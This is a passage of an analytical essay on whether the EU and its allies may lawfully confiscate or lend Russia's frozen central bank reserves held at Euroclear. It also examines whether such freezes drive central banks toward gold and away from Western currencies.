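The argument from set-off fails because set-off requires two parties to owe each other money, as Iran and its American banks did. Euroclear owes money to the Bank of Russia, but Russia owes reparations to Ukraine, not to Belgium or Euroclear. The Public International Law and Policy Group's *Repurposing Frozen Russian Assets* (2023) concludes that no right of set-off would justify confiscation, which leaves countermeasures as the only defence.

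Many supporters of confiscation defend it as a countermeasure. In a May 2024 memorandum, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seizure of Russian Assets*, Philippe Sands, Harold Koh, Dapo Akande and eight other lawyers argue that states may use countermeasures both to make Russia pay compensation and to "effectuate that compensation with the offending State's assets". The New Lines Institute (2023) also favours suspending Russia's immunity as a countermeasure.

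Just Security replies that inducing Russia to pay is different from paying on its behalf. Article 49 refers to inducing a state, and the French version of the ICJ's Danube judgment uses *inciter*, meaning to encourage. States seized foreigners' property to satisfy claims for centuries, but the commission considered that purpose and dropped it, partly to prevent abuse. This is the better reading of the 2001 articles, though it does not show that they strike the right balance. The Just Security piece also suggests that states could agree on "compensatory" countermeasures against aggressors if enough of them supported the change.

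Other lawyers look for a justification outside countermeasures. Kamminga's *Confiscating Russia's Frozen Central Bank Assets* (2023) accepts that confiscation is not a countermeasure but argues that it may be a "lawful measure" to repair the damage. Article 54 uses that phrase, but the commission says in its commentary that it chose the words to avoid taking a side, so they cannot make a measure lawful by themselves. Voetelink would allow confiscation only in extreme circumstances and concedes that customary law does not yet support it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Targeting the Assets of the Russian Central Bank* (2024) considers collective self-defence, the right to help a state under attack. That could perhaps justify taking money to pay for Ukraine's defence, but it is harder to apply to rebuilding after the war.

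### Does immunity bind governments?

Immunity protects reserves from creditors in court, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether it also stops a government from acting against them without a judge. Janig traces the dispute to the commission's early work on immunity, published in 1980. Some of the commission's members thought immunity could limit governments and legislatures too, while others saw little or no evidence for this.

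Those who think immunity limits only courts point to the UN convention on immunity, which refers to courts and judicial proceedings. Wuerth (2023), in *Central Bank Immunity, Sanctions, and Sovereign Wealth Funds*, argues on this basis that freezing a central bank's assets does not involve immunity. Kamminga applies the same reasoning to confiscation by direct government order. Moiseienko tends to agree, partly because states with no stake in earlier freezes never complained that those freezes breached immunity. But he writes that "it would take a brave legal counsel" to tell a government that this alone made its freeze lawful.

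On the other side, van der Horst argues in *Illegal, Unless* (2023) that states have immunity because they are equals, with no authority over one another, and that a finance ministry exercises authority just as a judge does. The UN convention does not cover executive action, so in his view customary law still governs it. He concludes that the freeze breached Russia's immunity but that states may be able to justify it as a countermeasure. Jean-Marc Thouvenin and Victor Grandaubert also hold that immunity protects against executive action. Janig agrees that such a rule exists, but would give the host state's public policy more weight than it has in court cases.

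The broader view better explains the purpose of immunity, since it would be odd if Belgium's ministers could do by decree what its judges may not do after a hearing, but the narrower view better fits how states have behaved. Even if the narrower view is right, a confiscation might breach the rule against taking foreign property without compensation. Wuerth herself holds that some proposals to confiscate Russia's reserves would violate immunity and could not qualify as countermeasures.

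### Reversibility and precedent

In 2000, while drafting the articles, Crawford told the commission that confiscation was "excluded entirely as a countermeasure because it would be irreversible". Just Security's *How to Make Russia Pay to Rebuild Ukraine* also treats irreversibility as a fatal problem. If Belgium froze €10 billion, it could offer to release the money in return for peace and reparations, but it couldn't make that offer if it had already given the money to Ukraine.

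Supporters can answer that money is replaceable, and that a later settlement could subtract €10 billion from what Russia owes. But Russia would still not get its deposit back, and a countermeasure is reversible only if the earlier position can be restored. The words "as far as possible" give supporters a slightly stronger argument. The commission's commentary says that a state with several effective options should choose a reversible one, and supporters can point out that more than four years of freezing have not made Russia comply. It is unclear whether this would allow an irreversible measure. The commission's debates suggest that it wanted to excuse lasting side effects, such as an airline's lost business, more than measures that are themselves permanent.

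Precedent is a danger mainly because each state judges for itself whether another has broken the law. A state acts at its own risk, but a powerful state runs less risk than a weak one. Governments that considered the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 illegal could use the memorandum's reasoning to confiscate American state assets for Iran's benefit.

A separate Just Security article replies that confiscating Russia's assets would hold all countries to the same limits on countermeasures. It also argues that if every state holding the assets acted together, depositors would have no reason to abandon any one reserve currency. States could limit the precedent further by requiring the General Assembly to issue a condemnation first. That would restrain individual governments, but it would make the safety of a country's reserves depend partly on how many allies it had.

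### What governments have done

In April 2024, the REPO Act (Rebuilding Economic Prosperity and Opportunity for Ukrainians) gave the US president the power to confiscate Russian state assets and transfer them to a Ukraine Support Fund. Laurence Tribe and other lawyers had already argued in a report for the Renew Democracy Initiative (2023) that the president could do this under IEEPA, the existing emergency law, and that the Constitution did not forbid it. Congress removed most of the doubt about the president's powers under American law, but it could not change international law for other states. No president is publicly known to have used the power by early December 2026, and most of the Russian money is in Belgium anyway.

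Since 2022, Canadian law has let the government ask a judge to order the permanent forfeiture of frozen assets. Kamminga cites the Canadian changes as evidence that international law may permit confiscation. They are weak evidence that a central bank's reserves may be confiscated, because, as Janig notes, Canada left its immunity law unchanged and the judge must still apply it. Bill S-278, which aimed to let the government dispose of foreign state assets, lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term in 2025. A British bill on seizing Russian state assets also failed to become law.

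Just Security finds no case since at least 1945 in which a state confiscated another's assets as a countermeasure. Past transfers had other justifications. Iran agreed to the 1981 payments. In 1992, the Security Council ordered states to transfer Iraqi oil money to a UN account, partly to compensate victims of the invasion of Kuwait. The United States was at war with Iraq when President Bush confiscated Iraqi funds in 2003. Bank Markazi lost its bonds through American courts. In the Afghan case, the United States relied on signatories it had certified. Kamminga treats the Afghan case as a warning that governments need safeguards against abuse.

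### Which courts could decide?

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) would be the obvious court, but it can hear a case only if both states consent, and Russia does not accept its general jurisdiction. The UN convention on immunity cannot be used because it is not in force. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion without Russia's agreement, but the opinion would not be binding. Russia is no longer a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so it cannot bring a new case at the European Court of Human Rights.

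The Bank of Russia's cases before the EU's General Court could decide whether the indefinite freeze is valid under EU law, but they may not settle much about countermeasures. The Kyiv School of Economics' *Ukraine Reparations Loan* (2025) notes that in a case brought by Venezuela, the court found it irrelevant whether EU sanctions were lawful countermeasures. The paper, which supports lending Ukraine the reserves, also interpreted the bank's decision to sue only in Moscow as a sign that it did not want to face a neutral court, but the bank filed its first case in Luxembourg about ten weeks later.

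In the United States, the owner could challenge a confiscation under the Constitution. A judge would first have to decide whether foreign states have the due process rights that protect people and companies, which is an open question.

### The 1989 investment treaty

Arbitration is another possibility. In 1989, Belgium and Luxembourg signed an investment treaty with the Soviet Union that still binds Russia. It protects investments from expropriation without compensation and sends some disputes to arbitrators, who do not answer to the EU's courts.

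Under Article 10, an investor can bring a claim against the host state. The Bank of Russia would face several obstacles:

- **Whether it is an investor.** Investment treaties mainly protect private investors, and the bank claims immunity because it does sovereign work. The ICJ used similar reasoning against Bank Markazi under a different treaty.
- **Whether the reserves are an investment in Belgium.** The Kyiv School of Economics argues that Euroclear mostly keeps records and that the cash is in the countries that issue each currency. This is less persuasive for euros, because Belgium is in the euro area.
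- **What the arbitrators may decide.** Article 10 may cover only the amount of compensation and how it is paid. Russia itself argued for a narrow reading when it was sued under the treaty in *Berschader v. Russia*, and the tribunal agreed in 2006. The bank might therefore need a Belgian court to find an expropriation first.

Russia could also bring a claim as a state under Article 9. The two governments would first try diplomacy and then a joint commission, and after six months Russia could ask for arbitration. Lawyers disagree about whether these arbitrators could award compensation or only interpret the treaty. They would have to apply general international law, so Belgium could plead countermeasures, and the case might produce the first ruling on whether countermeasures can include confiscation.

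The Kyiv School of Economics rates the risk to Belgium as low, partly because a loan would leave the Bank of Russia's claim on Euroclear intact and so cause the bank no loss. Belgium could not make that argument after a confiscation. The sanctioned businessman Mikhail Fridman is already claiming $16 billion from Luxembourg under the treaty, but he is a private investor, so he avoids the first obstacle the bank would face.

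EU courts may not enforce an award over the frozen reserves, so Russia would have to look for Belgian state property outside the EU, where Belgium could invoke its own immunity from execution. An award could still embarrass Belgium and complicate its affairs in countries willing to recognise it.

Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, called this risk a "Sword of Damocles", according to IISD's *1989 Investment Treaty Complicates EU Plans to Use Russian Assets*. In December 2025, EU leaders decided against a loan based on the reserves, partly because of this risk. Belgium had reportedly demanded that all member states end their investment treaties with Russia. Ending the treaties might not remove the risk quickly, because such treaties commonly keep protecting existing investments for years afterward.

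## Why has the EU not spent the balances at Euroclear?

The EU has collected about €8 billion of income from Russia's frozen reserves, but it has not spent any of the roughly €185 billion at Euroclear that produced it. One reason is doubt about whether international law allows confiscation. Another is that Euroclear owes the money to the Bank of Russia, so a government that takes the cash must be ready to replace it if the debt falls due. In December 2025 Belgium asked the other member states to promise to replace the money, with no upper limit. They refused, and borrowed €90 billion from investors for Ukraine instead.

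### Taking the income

The EU took the income in two steps. In February 2024 the Council ordered depositories to account separately for their earnings from the blocked cash and barred them from distributing the profit to shareholders. In May it imposed a 99.7 per cent levy on the profit left after costs and Belgian corporation tax. Most of the early payments went on weapons for Ukraine. The latest payment, €1.4 billion for the first half of 2026, arrived on 3 August, according to *EU receives €1.4 billion in revenue from immobilised Russian assets* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

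The levy was easy for Euroclear to accept. It left the cash in place and did not change what Euroclear owed, so it could reduce Euroclear's profit but not make it insolvent. But the levy raises money slowly. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in November 2026 that his country would need €115 billion in outside support in 2027, about 35 times the €3.3 billion that Euroclear set aside for the levy in 2025.

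### Borrowing against the income

In 2024 the EU and the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about €45 billion, including €18.1 billion from the EU, to give it many years of this income at once. The lenders raise the money themselves. Euroclear keeps paying the levy to the EU, which passes most of it to Ukraine, which can use it only to repay the lenders.

The loans run until 2042 and will take about €70 billion to repay, according to Report's *EU Commission plans to keep Russian assets frozen* (2026). The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty explains that this figure assumes interest of 3 per cent a year. If the levy brought in €3–4 billion a year, it would raise €48–64 billion from 2027 to 2042. The income could therefore fall short even if the reserves stayed frozen throughout, and it would stop if the freeze ended early. This gives all the G7 lenders a financial reason to keep the reserves frozen.

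### The hole in Euroclear's balance sheet

By autumn 2025 the European Commission wanted to use the cash itself, because Ukraine could hardly take on more ordinary debt. Ukraine's public debt had grown from less than half of GDP before the invasion to 85 per cent, or more than 100 per cent counting the G7 loans, according to the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

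A simplified balance sheet for Euroclear shows why the EU could not just take the money. The figures are rounded and in billions of euros. Capital is what would be left for the shareholders after Euroclear paid all its debts.

| | Now | EU takes the cash | EU swaps the cash for EU debt | Cash and debt both move elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from Russian reserves | 185 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EU debt | 0 | 0 | 185 | 0 |
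| Other assets | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Owed to the Bank of Russia | 185 | 185 | 185 | 0 |
| Owed to others | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| **Capital** | **9** | **−176** | **9** | **9** |

If the EU took the cash and did nothing else, Euroclear would have €55 billion of assets and €231 billion of debts. The freeze would still stop the Bank of Russia from collecting, but the debt would remain in Euroclear's accounts. A bank that is €176 billion short cannot keep its licence, and other clients would probably withdraw their cash before the supervisors acted. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, told the Belgian newspaper Le Soir in November 2026 that transferring the assets without the matching liabilities would bankrupt the company, according to Camer.be's *Avoirs russes*.

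### How the Commission meant to fill it

The Commission's answer, which it proposed on 3 December 2025, was the swap in the third column. The "Reparations Loan" would have worked like this:

1. Euroclear and other financial institutions lend the EU their cash from the Russian reserves and receive EU debt of the same value.
2. The EU lends up to €210 billion to Ukraine, in instalments.
3. Ukraine repays the EU only when it receives reparations from Russia, in money or in assets other than territory.
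4. The EU repays Euroclear, and Euroclear pays the Bank of Russia once the freeze has ended.

The Commission argued that the loan would not be confiscation, because it would leave the Bank of Russia's claim on Euroclear unchanged. The Commission also called the loan reversible, because each borrower would eventually repay its lender.

The chain works if the freeze lasts until Russia pays. But if the freeze ended in two years without any reparations, the Bank of Russia could demand its €185 billion from Euroclear at once, and Euroclear would have to ask the EU for it. The EU could not ask Ukraine, which would not owe anything yet.

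The European Commission planned three layers of protection against this. Member states would first give the EU guarantees, payable on demand, in proportion to their national incomes. A state with 4 per cent of the EU's income would guarantee €8.4 billion of a €210 billion loan. If the guarantees were not enough, the EU would borrow the money through a special liquidity mechanism. As a last resort, it would meet its obligations with EU debt securities, which Euroclear would have to sell or borrow against to raise cash. The Commission concluded that there was "no scenario" in which the EU would fail to repay Euroclear.

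This was a reasonable answer to the problem in the table, but it depended on member states volunteering guarantees. The EU could pay out the loan only as each guarantee agreement took effect. The guarantees covered what the EU had borrowed, which was a smaller risk than the one that worried Belgium.

The Commission offered separate protection against losses from lawsuits. If a claimant won an arbitral award against Belgium over the freeze and seized €1 billion of Belgian property outside the EU, the EU would compensate Belgium. It would then subtract €1 billion from its debt to Euroclear, and Euroclear would subtract the same amount from its debt to the Bank of Russia. These deductions would prevent Russia from being paid twice, but they would also let the EU reduce the Bank of Russia's claim without the bank's consent, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to leave that claim alone.

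The G7 loans were a further complication, because the income repaying them came from the cash that the EU wanted to borrow. The Commission therefore reserved part of the new loan, until the end of 2055, to keep up those repayments.

### A freeze that no single government can end

All this required a freeze that would survive the votes every six months on renewing sanctions. Hungary and Slovakia opposed giving Ukraine more support, and either could have blocked the next renewal (Fortune, 2025). An American peace plan in November had also proposed uses for the frozen money that Ukraine and its European supporters rejected.

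The EU avoided those votes on 12 December by making the freeze indefinite through Regulation 2025/2600, which is based on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation" and requires only a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

The lack of an expiry date matters at least as much as the voting rule, because the Council would have to amend the regulation, on a proposal from the Commission, to wind the ban down. A large enough minority can now in practice keep the freeze going, whereas a single government could previously end it. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, welcomed this because "no one will decide in place of the Europeans the use of these funds".

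To use Article 122, the Council of the European Union had to connect the reserves to the EU's own economy. It argued that Russia's public finances were under strain, so Russia would spend any money it got back on the war. The Council said this would allow more sabotage, cyberattacks and drone flights in EU countries, and that a longer war would force European governments to spend more on Ukraine. As evidence of the war's economic damage so far, it noted that the typical member state's annual growth in 2022 and 2023 was 1.9 percentage points below the Commission's earlier forecast.

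Critics think this stretches Article 122 too far. A Mondaq legal note on the regulation quotes the treaty's example of a suitable emergency, a severe shortage of certain products, notably energy. If the Council could use the article whenever a hostile state might do economic damage, it could avoid the national veto on almost any sanction. The best reply is that the treaty introduces shortages with "in particular", so they are only one example.

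The Council's evidence is weaker than its reading of the text. Most of the harm it listed happened while the reserves were already frozen, so that harm is poor evidence of what releasing them would do. The Council's prediction is plausible, but it depends on Russia's future military decisions, and responding to those is usually a matter for foreign policy. EU judges may decide the question in the Bank of Russia's pending case in Luxembourg.

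The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on emergency measures* (2025) would also have obliged depositories to invest the cash in EU debt, the first step of the Reparations Loan, but the Council left this obligation out of the regulation. Depositories must manage the cash separately and report on it to the Commission every three months, but they do not have to lend it to anyone. The Commission must complete its first yearly review of the ban by 31 December 2026.

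### Belgium's price

By the end of 2025, most of the large member states supported using the reserves. *Time for the EU to Decide*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), says that France and Germany joined the Polish, Nordic and Baltic governments, which had promoted the idea for some time. Italy and the Netherlands followed. On 8 December the leaders of Ireland, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden urged the EU to "move ahead quickly", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland among seven EU leaders urging action on Ukraine reparations loan plan* (2025).

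The other member states could formally have outvoted Belgium. The European Parliament's *Establishing the Reparations Loan to Ukraine* (2025) notes that the Commission proposed the loan under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, under which the Council decides by qualified majority. But EU leaders usually seek consensus at summits, and outvoting Belgium would have forced the plan on the government whose country faced the largest losses.

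Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, wanted the other states to cover every legal and financial consequence of Russian retaliation, with no cap. According to Reporter.gr's Greek summary of *Politico*'s reporting, the other leaders found this too much.

De Wever had good reason to reject a cap on the guarantee. A guarantee of €185 billion could replace the cash, but Belgium might also face claims for damages and interest, and Euroclear might lose clients. The Bank of Russia's suit, filed six days before the summit, showed the scale of the risk. It sought about €200 billion, roughly a third of Belgium's annual output of just over €600 billion.

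He could also point out that if the risk was as small as the Commission claimed, an unlimited guarantee would cost the other governments nothing. This argument is strong but not decisive. A finance minister may refuse to sign an unlimited promise, even one that will probably never cost anything, because a parliament cannot judge whether the country could afford it. The other governments were willing to share a loss with a known maximum, but Belgium feared a loss whose maximum nobody could estimate.

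At the summit on 18 and 19 December, the leaders chose to raise €90 billion on the financial markets and lend it to Ukraine, which has to repay it only after Russia pays reparations. The EU budget guarantees the debt. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia did not want to contribute, so the other states used enhanced cooperation, a treaty procedure that lets a group of member states go ahead without the rest. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) put this into legal form in January, and the EU approved the loan in April.

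For Ukraine, the terms resembled those of the abandoned loan, though the amount was less than half as large. The main difference was that European taxpayers took the risk. They will pay the interest, and if Russia never pays reparations, they may have to repay the €90 billion too.

The leaders also reserved the right to use Russia's assets to repay the loan, but doing so did not create that right. If they tried to use the assets, they would face the same dispute over confiscation, and someone would still have to cancel or replace Euroclear's debt to the Bank of Russia. The Kyiv Independent reports that Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, expects peace talks to settle what finally happens to the assets. That may be the easiest solution, since Russia could give up its claim in a treaty.

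### The letter of August 2026

The €90 billion was meant to cover about two-thirds of Ukraine's needs until the end of 2027, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Swedish EU letter reopens debate over frozen Russian assets* (2026). By August 2026 Zelensky was reporting a €23 billion gap in the defence budget.

On 27 August the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden called for the EU to reopen the question, according to The Straits Times' *Four EU countries seek to reopen debate on Russian frozen assets* (2026). Their foreign ministers had written to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. Aris (2026) adds in *Four EU foreign ministers reopen the fight over Russia's €210bn* that they wanted to act before upcoming elections made agreement harder. They asked the Commission's experts to explore "new options", according to Central Banking's *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset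 seizure*. Any solution would have to spread the risk over all member states so that none carried a disproportionate burden.

The four governments had thus accepted Belgium's main complaint, but they did not offer the unlimited guarantee that would have met it. Hyra and Bereziuk report in *Four EU countries called on Brussels to resume negotiations* that the Commission's spokesman, Balázs Ujvari, said the issue had been on the agenda since the previous December's summit. An EU official admitted to the Financial Times that nobody had come up with a new option since that summit, but said a change in politics might make the old legal proposals workable, according to the Russian news site The Insider.

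Belgian officials took different positions in public. The foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, said in Kyiv in mid-August that Belgium was open to using the assets if other countries shared the risks. By early September Belgium was pointing Ukraine to the next European loan instead (Zoria, 2026, *Belgium points Ukraine to next year's European loan*). In October De Wever told the Belgian parliament he was "certain" that the Commission would not propose a new operation with the Russian assets, adding, "that is also what has been said" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate*).

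### Moving the money to another custodian

The most concrete new idea from outside the EU institutions was to move the reserves from Euroclear to a European custodian. Hugo Dixon, who leads a campaign called "the Russian transfer", proposed it, and Ukraine's finance minister, Serhii Marchenko, presented a similar idea in Brussels in September. Dixon's draft regulation would reimburse anyone for a "loss, cost, or expense" caused by the transfer or by Russian retaliation.

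Euroclear would have a €176 billion shortfall if only the cash moved (the table's second column), but its capital would stay at €9 billion if the debt moved too (the last column).

The second version solves the accounting problem but leaves a legal one. A debtor normally needs the creditor's consent before someone else can take over the debt, and the Bank of Russia would be very unlikely to give it. EU law could override that requirement inside the EU, but a court in Moscow or Hong Kong might still hold Euroclear to its original contract, leaving it facing a claim for cash it had already given up. Urbain therefore wanted any transfer to come with guarantees that lasted until the war ended or the duty to repay disappeared.

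Dixon had no clear answer on who would pay the compensation. He told the Kyiv Independent that the EU would have to decide how to fund it if the need arose, and that the regulation did not have to settle this in advance. At the European Parliament's hearing on 19 November 2026, Euroclear's De Pauw rejected the proposals made so far and warned that investors were again asking about Europe's respect for property, as they had in 2025.

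This was much the same disagreement as in December 2025. The campaigners wanted to decide first and deal with losses later, while Euroclear wanted a payer it could hold to a deadline.

### The €45 billion loan and the November summit

The day before the hearing, the Commission had proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion in 2027. It again planned to borrow the money. When journalists asked about the Russian assets, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and Dombrovskis mentioned only uses that existing rules allowed.

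A week later, Russian media claimed that the Commission meant to keep the assets frozen for at least 35 years, but that figure was TASS's own calculation and not a Commission plan. Ujvari had reportedly said that income from the assets would repay the G7 loans, the new €45 billion and another €25 billion from partners outside the EU. TASS added these up to about €140 billion and divided by €4 billion a year. The calculation does show that the income is too small to repay everything politicians want it to, since the G7 loans may use all of it until 2042.

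EU leaders met in late November to agree on the loan and on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, and the talks ended on 27 November without a deal on either. European Council president António Costa said that 24 of the 27 governments supported the loan. That was enough to approve it, but all 27 had to approve the budget guarantee behind it, as The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026) explains. The three holdouts each had a different reason:

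- **Slovakia.** Prime Minister Robert Fico said the money was not really a loan, because Ukraine would repay it only from Russian reparations that would never come.
- **The Czech Republic.** Prime Minister Andrej Babiš wanted €3.2 billion restored to his country in the EU's next budget.
- **Hungary.** Prime Minister Péter Magyar, whose new government is friendlier to Ukraine than the last one, said his country could afford only humanitarian aid.

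German chancellor Friedrich Merz made a compromise harder by refusing to agree to the seven-year budget unless all 27 states took part in the loan. Fico called this "blackmail". Bulgaria supported the loan but would contribute only to its non-military part, according to Fraza's *ЄС не погодив нову фінансову допомогу Україні на 45 млрд євро*.

The failure made the Russian cash more attractive, because Belgium's alternative required governments to keep borrowing. Commission officials estimate that interest on the loans to Ukraine already costs more than €10 billion a year. But De Wever had not changed his mind, and in October the United States had suggested releasing some of the reserves to restart ceasefire talks. Russia's foreign ministry repeated on 2 December that Russia would not pay reparations. By early December, no government had publicly offered Belgium the guarantee it wanted. Leaders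 were due to resume their talks on 17 December, according to TASS's *What is known about failure of EU summit*.

### Who resisted?

Euroclear opposed using the reserves from the start. It had no vote, but its warnings mattered because Belgium adopted them. A custodian of Euroclear's size has more influence than most companies because it can credibly tell its government that its own failure would be a national disaster.

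Belgium did the most to stop the Reparations Loan, and succeeded in December 2025 even though it had no veto over it. Its legal position had been stronger in 2022, but it did not veto the first freeze, which it could have done because the freeze was a foreign policy measure.

The main difference is who would have borne the cost. The freeze left Euroclear with as much cash as it owed, gave it billions in interest, brought Belgium extra tax and required no guarantees. Under the loan, Euroclear would have handed over the cash but still owed the debt, leaving it and Belgium exposed if the guarantees fell short. Belgium also had more time to organise its opposition. Von der Leyen proposed the loan in September 2025, three months before the summit, whereas governments froze the reserves over a weekend.

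The other governments also resisted, though less visibly. Those that wanted to spend the money could have tried to outvote Belgium or given it an unlimited guarantee, but did neither. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic objected to paying for Ukraine, which is different from protecting Russia's property. Their objections to the new loan may even increase the pressure to use the reserves.

Those who opposed the loan were not trying to return the Bank of Russia's money. Belgium voted for the indefinite freeze less than a week before it blocked the loan. The Bank of Russia still has a claim on €185 billion partly because Belgium and its allies could not agree on how to insure each other. If they do agree, the bank will have no vote and will have to rely on the courts.

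## Do freezes drive other depositors away?

Euroclear and Belgium opposed the Reparations Loan partly because they feared that other depositors would leave. If a country would lose enough business by freezing or confiscating reserves, its government has a reason to hold back even when no court can stop it. Since 2022 central banks have bought far more gold than before, and China seems to have changed custodians. But central banks still keep nearly all their currency reserves in currencies issued by governments that froze Russia's reserves. Fear of losing depositors has therefore done little to prevent freezes. It has probably helped to prevent confiscation, although no government has tested how depositors would react to that.

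### What a frightened depositor would do

A state that fears sanctions can change the currency of its reserves, their custodian, or both. Moving US Treasury bonds from Euroclear to a custodian in Dubai would put them beyond the reach of Belgium's orders but not those of the US. Swapping them for French bonds held at Euroclear would make the state depend less on the US and more on the EU.

If the 2022 freeze frightened many states, they should have shifted reserves from dollars, euros, pounds and yen into gold and yuan, and moved securities to custodians outside the coalition. The states most likely to face sanctions should have done so first.

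### The currencies barely moved

The main evidence on currencies is the IMF's COFER survey, which combines confidential reports from 149 economies. At the end of 2021 the dollar made up about 59 per cent of the world's foreign exchange reserves, the euro about 21 per cent and the yuan about 2.8 per cent. By the end of June 2026 the dollar's share was 56.70 per cent, the euro's 20.60 per cent and the yuan's 2.11 per cent, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf?*. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because in 2025 the IMF began estimating the currency mix of reserves that countries do not break down by currency.

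Exchange rates also distort currencies' shares of reserves. If central banks hold $600 billion in dollars and $400 billion worth of euros, the dollar's share is 60 per cent. If the euro then rises by 10 per cent, the euros are worth $440 billion and the dollar's share falls to 57.7 per cent, although nobody has sold any dollars. In the second quarter of 2025, the dollar's share fell from 57.79 to 56.32 per cent, and *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz, 2025) attributed nearly all of the fall to exchange rates. The European Central Bank's *The international role of the euro* (2026) finds that, at constant exchange rates, the dollar's share stayed at about 57 per cent throughout 2025 and the euro's at about 20 per cent.

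In the second quarter of 2026, by contrast, central banks' euro holdings rose by almost $100 billion, mostly through purchases, while their dollar holdings stayed at about $7.5 trillion. This is hard to reconcile with central banks leaving hosts that freeze reserves, because the EU holds most of Russia's blocked money and had made the freeze indefinite only months earlier. The yuan, the obvious alternative for countries worried about a Western freeze, has made no net gain since 2021.

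### More gold, and a much higher price

Gold, which COFER leaves out, shows the clearest change. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 tonnes in 2025, well above earlier norms. At the end of 2025 gold made up 27 per cent of official reserves, ahead of US Treasury bonds at 22 per cent, partly because its price had risen by about 30 per cent in 2024 and 60 per cent in 2025. The ECB calculates that at the price of late 2023, gold would have made up 16 per cent and Treasuries 26 per cent.

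The purchases are also small compared with total reserves. Bindseil, Daskalova and Senner (2026) value 1,000 tonnes at about $100 billion, using a price of $3,000 an ounce. Spending that much would turn less than 1 per cent of the world's $13.2 trillion of currency reserves into gold each year.

Since the invasion of Ukraine, China has reported buying over 350 tonnes of gold, Poland 320, Türkiye 220 and India 130. China may well fear a Western freeze, but Poland votes on EU sanctions and has much more reason to fear Russia. The ECB finds that large buyers tend to be in regions with a higher risk of conflict. But gold held at home can protect against a war, a freeze or inflation, so we can't tell from a purchase alone which of these worried the buyer.

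Surveys of reserve managers suggest that a minority are concerned about sanctions. In a 2024 survey of nearly 60 central banks by the World Gold Council, an industry body, about a quarter said that sanctions risk or expected changes in the monetary order influenced their gold holdings. In another survey, over two-thirds of the central banks that took geopolitical risk into account had not changed the currencies they held. Concern may be growing. In a survey published in April 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East, 70 per cent called geopolitics their most significant risk that year. *Working group minutes* (Hinge, 2026) reported in November that central banks were considering diversifying into gold, emerging-market assets and shares.

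### Where the gold is

Governments can also freeze gold kept abroad, so its location matters. The World Gold Council asks central banks where they keep at least part of their gold, and each bank can name several places. The table combines figures from the World Gold Council's *Technical and operational considerations of reserves management*, its 2026 edition and Miningmx's *Central banks likely to increase gold reserves in next 12 months*.

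| Answer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 55% | 64% | 57% |
| At home | 41% | 59% | 49% |
| New York Fed | – | 17% | 14% |
| Swiss National Bank | – | 12% | 6% |
| Preferred not to say | – | 8% | 20% |

The share storing gold at home jumped in 2025 and then fell back, but the last row makes the fall hard to interpret, because a central bank that has quietly brought its gold home has good reason not to say so. The mix of respondents also changes from year to year, which can easily move these percentages.

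A question about recent changes is more useful. In 2026, 9 per cent of respondents said they had increased domestic storage over the previous year, up from 5 per cent in 2025, and 10 per cent said they had spread their gold over more foreign locations, up from 2 per cent. The survey did not ask where repatriated gold had come from (Devitt 2026), so we can't tell which hosts lost business. London was still the most popular location, even though the UK had also frozen Russia's reserves.

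### Do sanctioned states buy more gold?

The best-known study, *Gold as International Reserves* (Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell, 2023), compares gold's share of reserves in countries with and without financial sanctions from the United States, the EU, Britain or Japan. It uses about 1,300 country-year observations and controls for inflation, growth, debt, trade, domestic gold production and other factors.

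Sanctions from any of the four issuers were associated with a gold share about 2 percentage points higher. When several issuers imposed sanctions together, the difference was about 4 points, so a country that would otherwise hold 10 per cent of its reserves in gold would hold about 14 per cent. Sanctions from only one issuer had no clear effect on the share. This fits the prediction, because a state facing a coalition has fewer currencies to move into. However, when the economists measured the quantity of gold instead of its share, sanctions from one issuer had a larger effect than joint sanctions.

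They also note that half of the ten largest yearly increases in a country's gold share since 2000 came during sanctions or within two years of them. But two of those five cases involved sanctions by Russia on Belarus and by South American blocs on Paraguay, which would give a central bank little reason to fear for its dollars. Of the other three cases, two also involve Belarus and one involves Türkiye.

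The data largely predate the freeze of Russia's reserves, and they cover states that were already under sanctions. A host worried about its reputation needs to know how depositors that aren't under sanctions react. *De-Dollarization?*, a Federal Reserve paper by Weiss (2025), comes closer to answering that. Weiss compared each country's yearly gold purchases with its official purchases of US assets from 2012 to 2023. If governments were swapping dollars for gold, they should have sold US assets in the years they bought gold.

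He found no consistent link over the whole period. In 2022 and 2023, after the freeze, governments that bought more gold also tended to buy more US assets. Of the 43 central banks that bought gold in those two years, 41 had been active in the gold market during the previous five. Some had started their buying programmes long before the freeze. Poland bought 125.7 tonnes in 2018–19 and 127.8 tonnes in 2022–23, while India bought less after the freeze than in the two years before it.

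Weiss adds that the link between sanctions and gold probably depends on a few influential observations. This weakens the case for a general effect, but the countries behind those observations may be the ones with reason to fear sanctions. He also left Russia and China, the two largest buyers of gold, out of his regressions, for good statistical reasons. He accepts that governments might have bought even more US assets if the freeze had not happened. His results are good evidence against a broad flight from the dollar, but much weaker evidence about whether a few states are leaving it.

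### How a few states can disappear in the total

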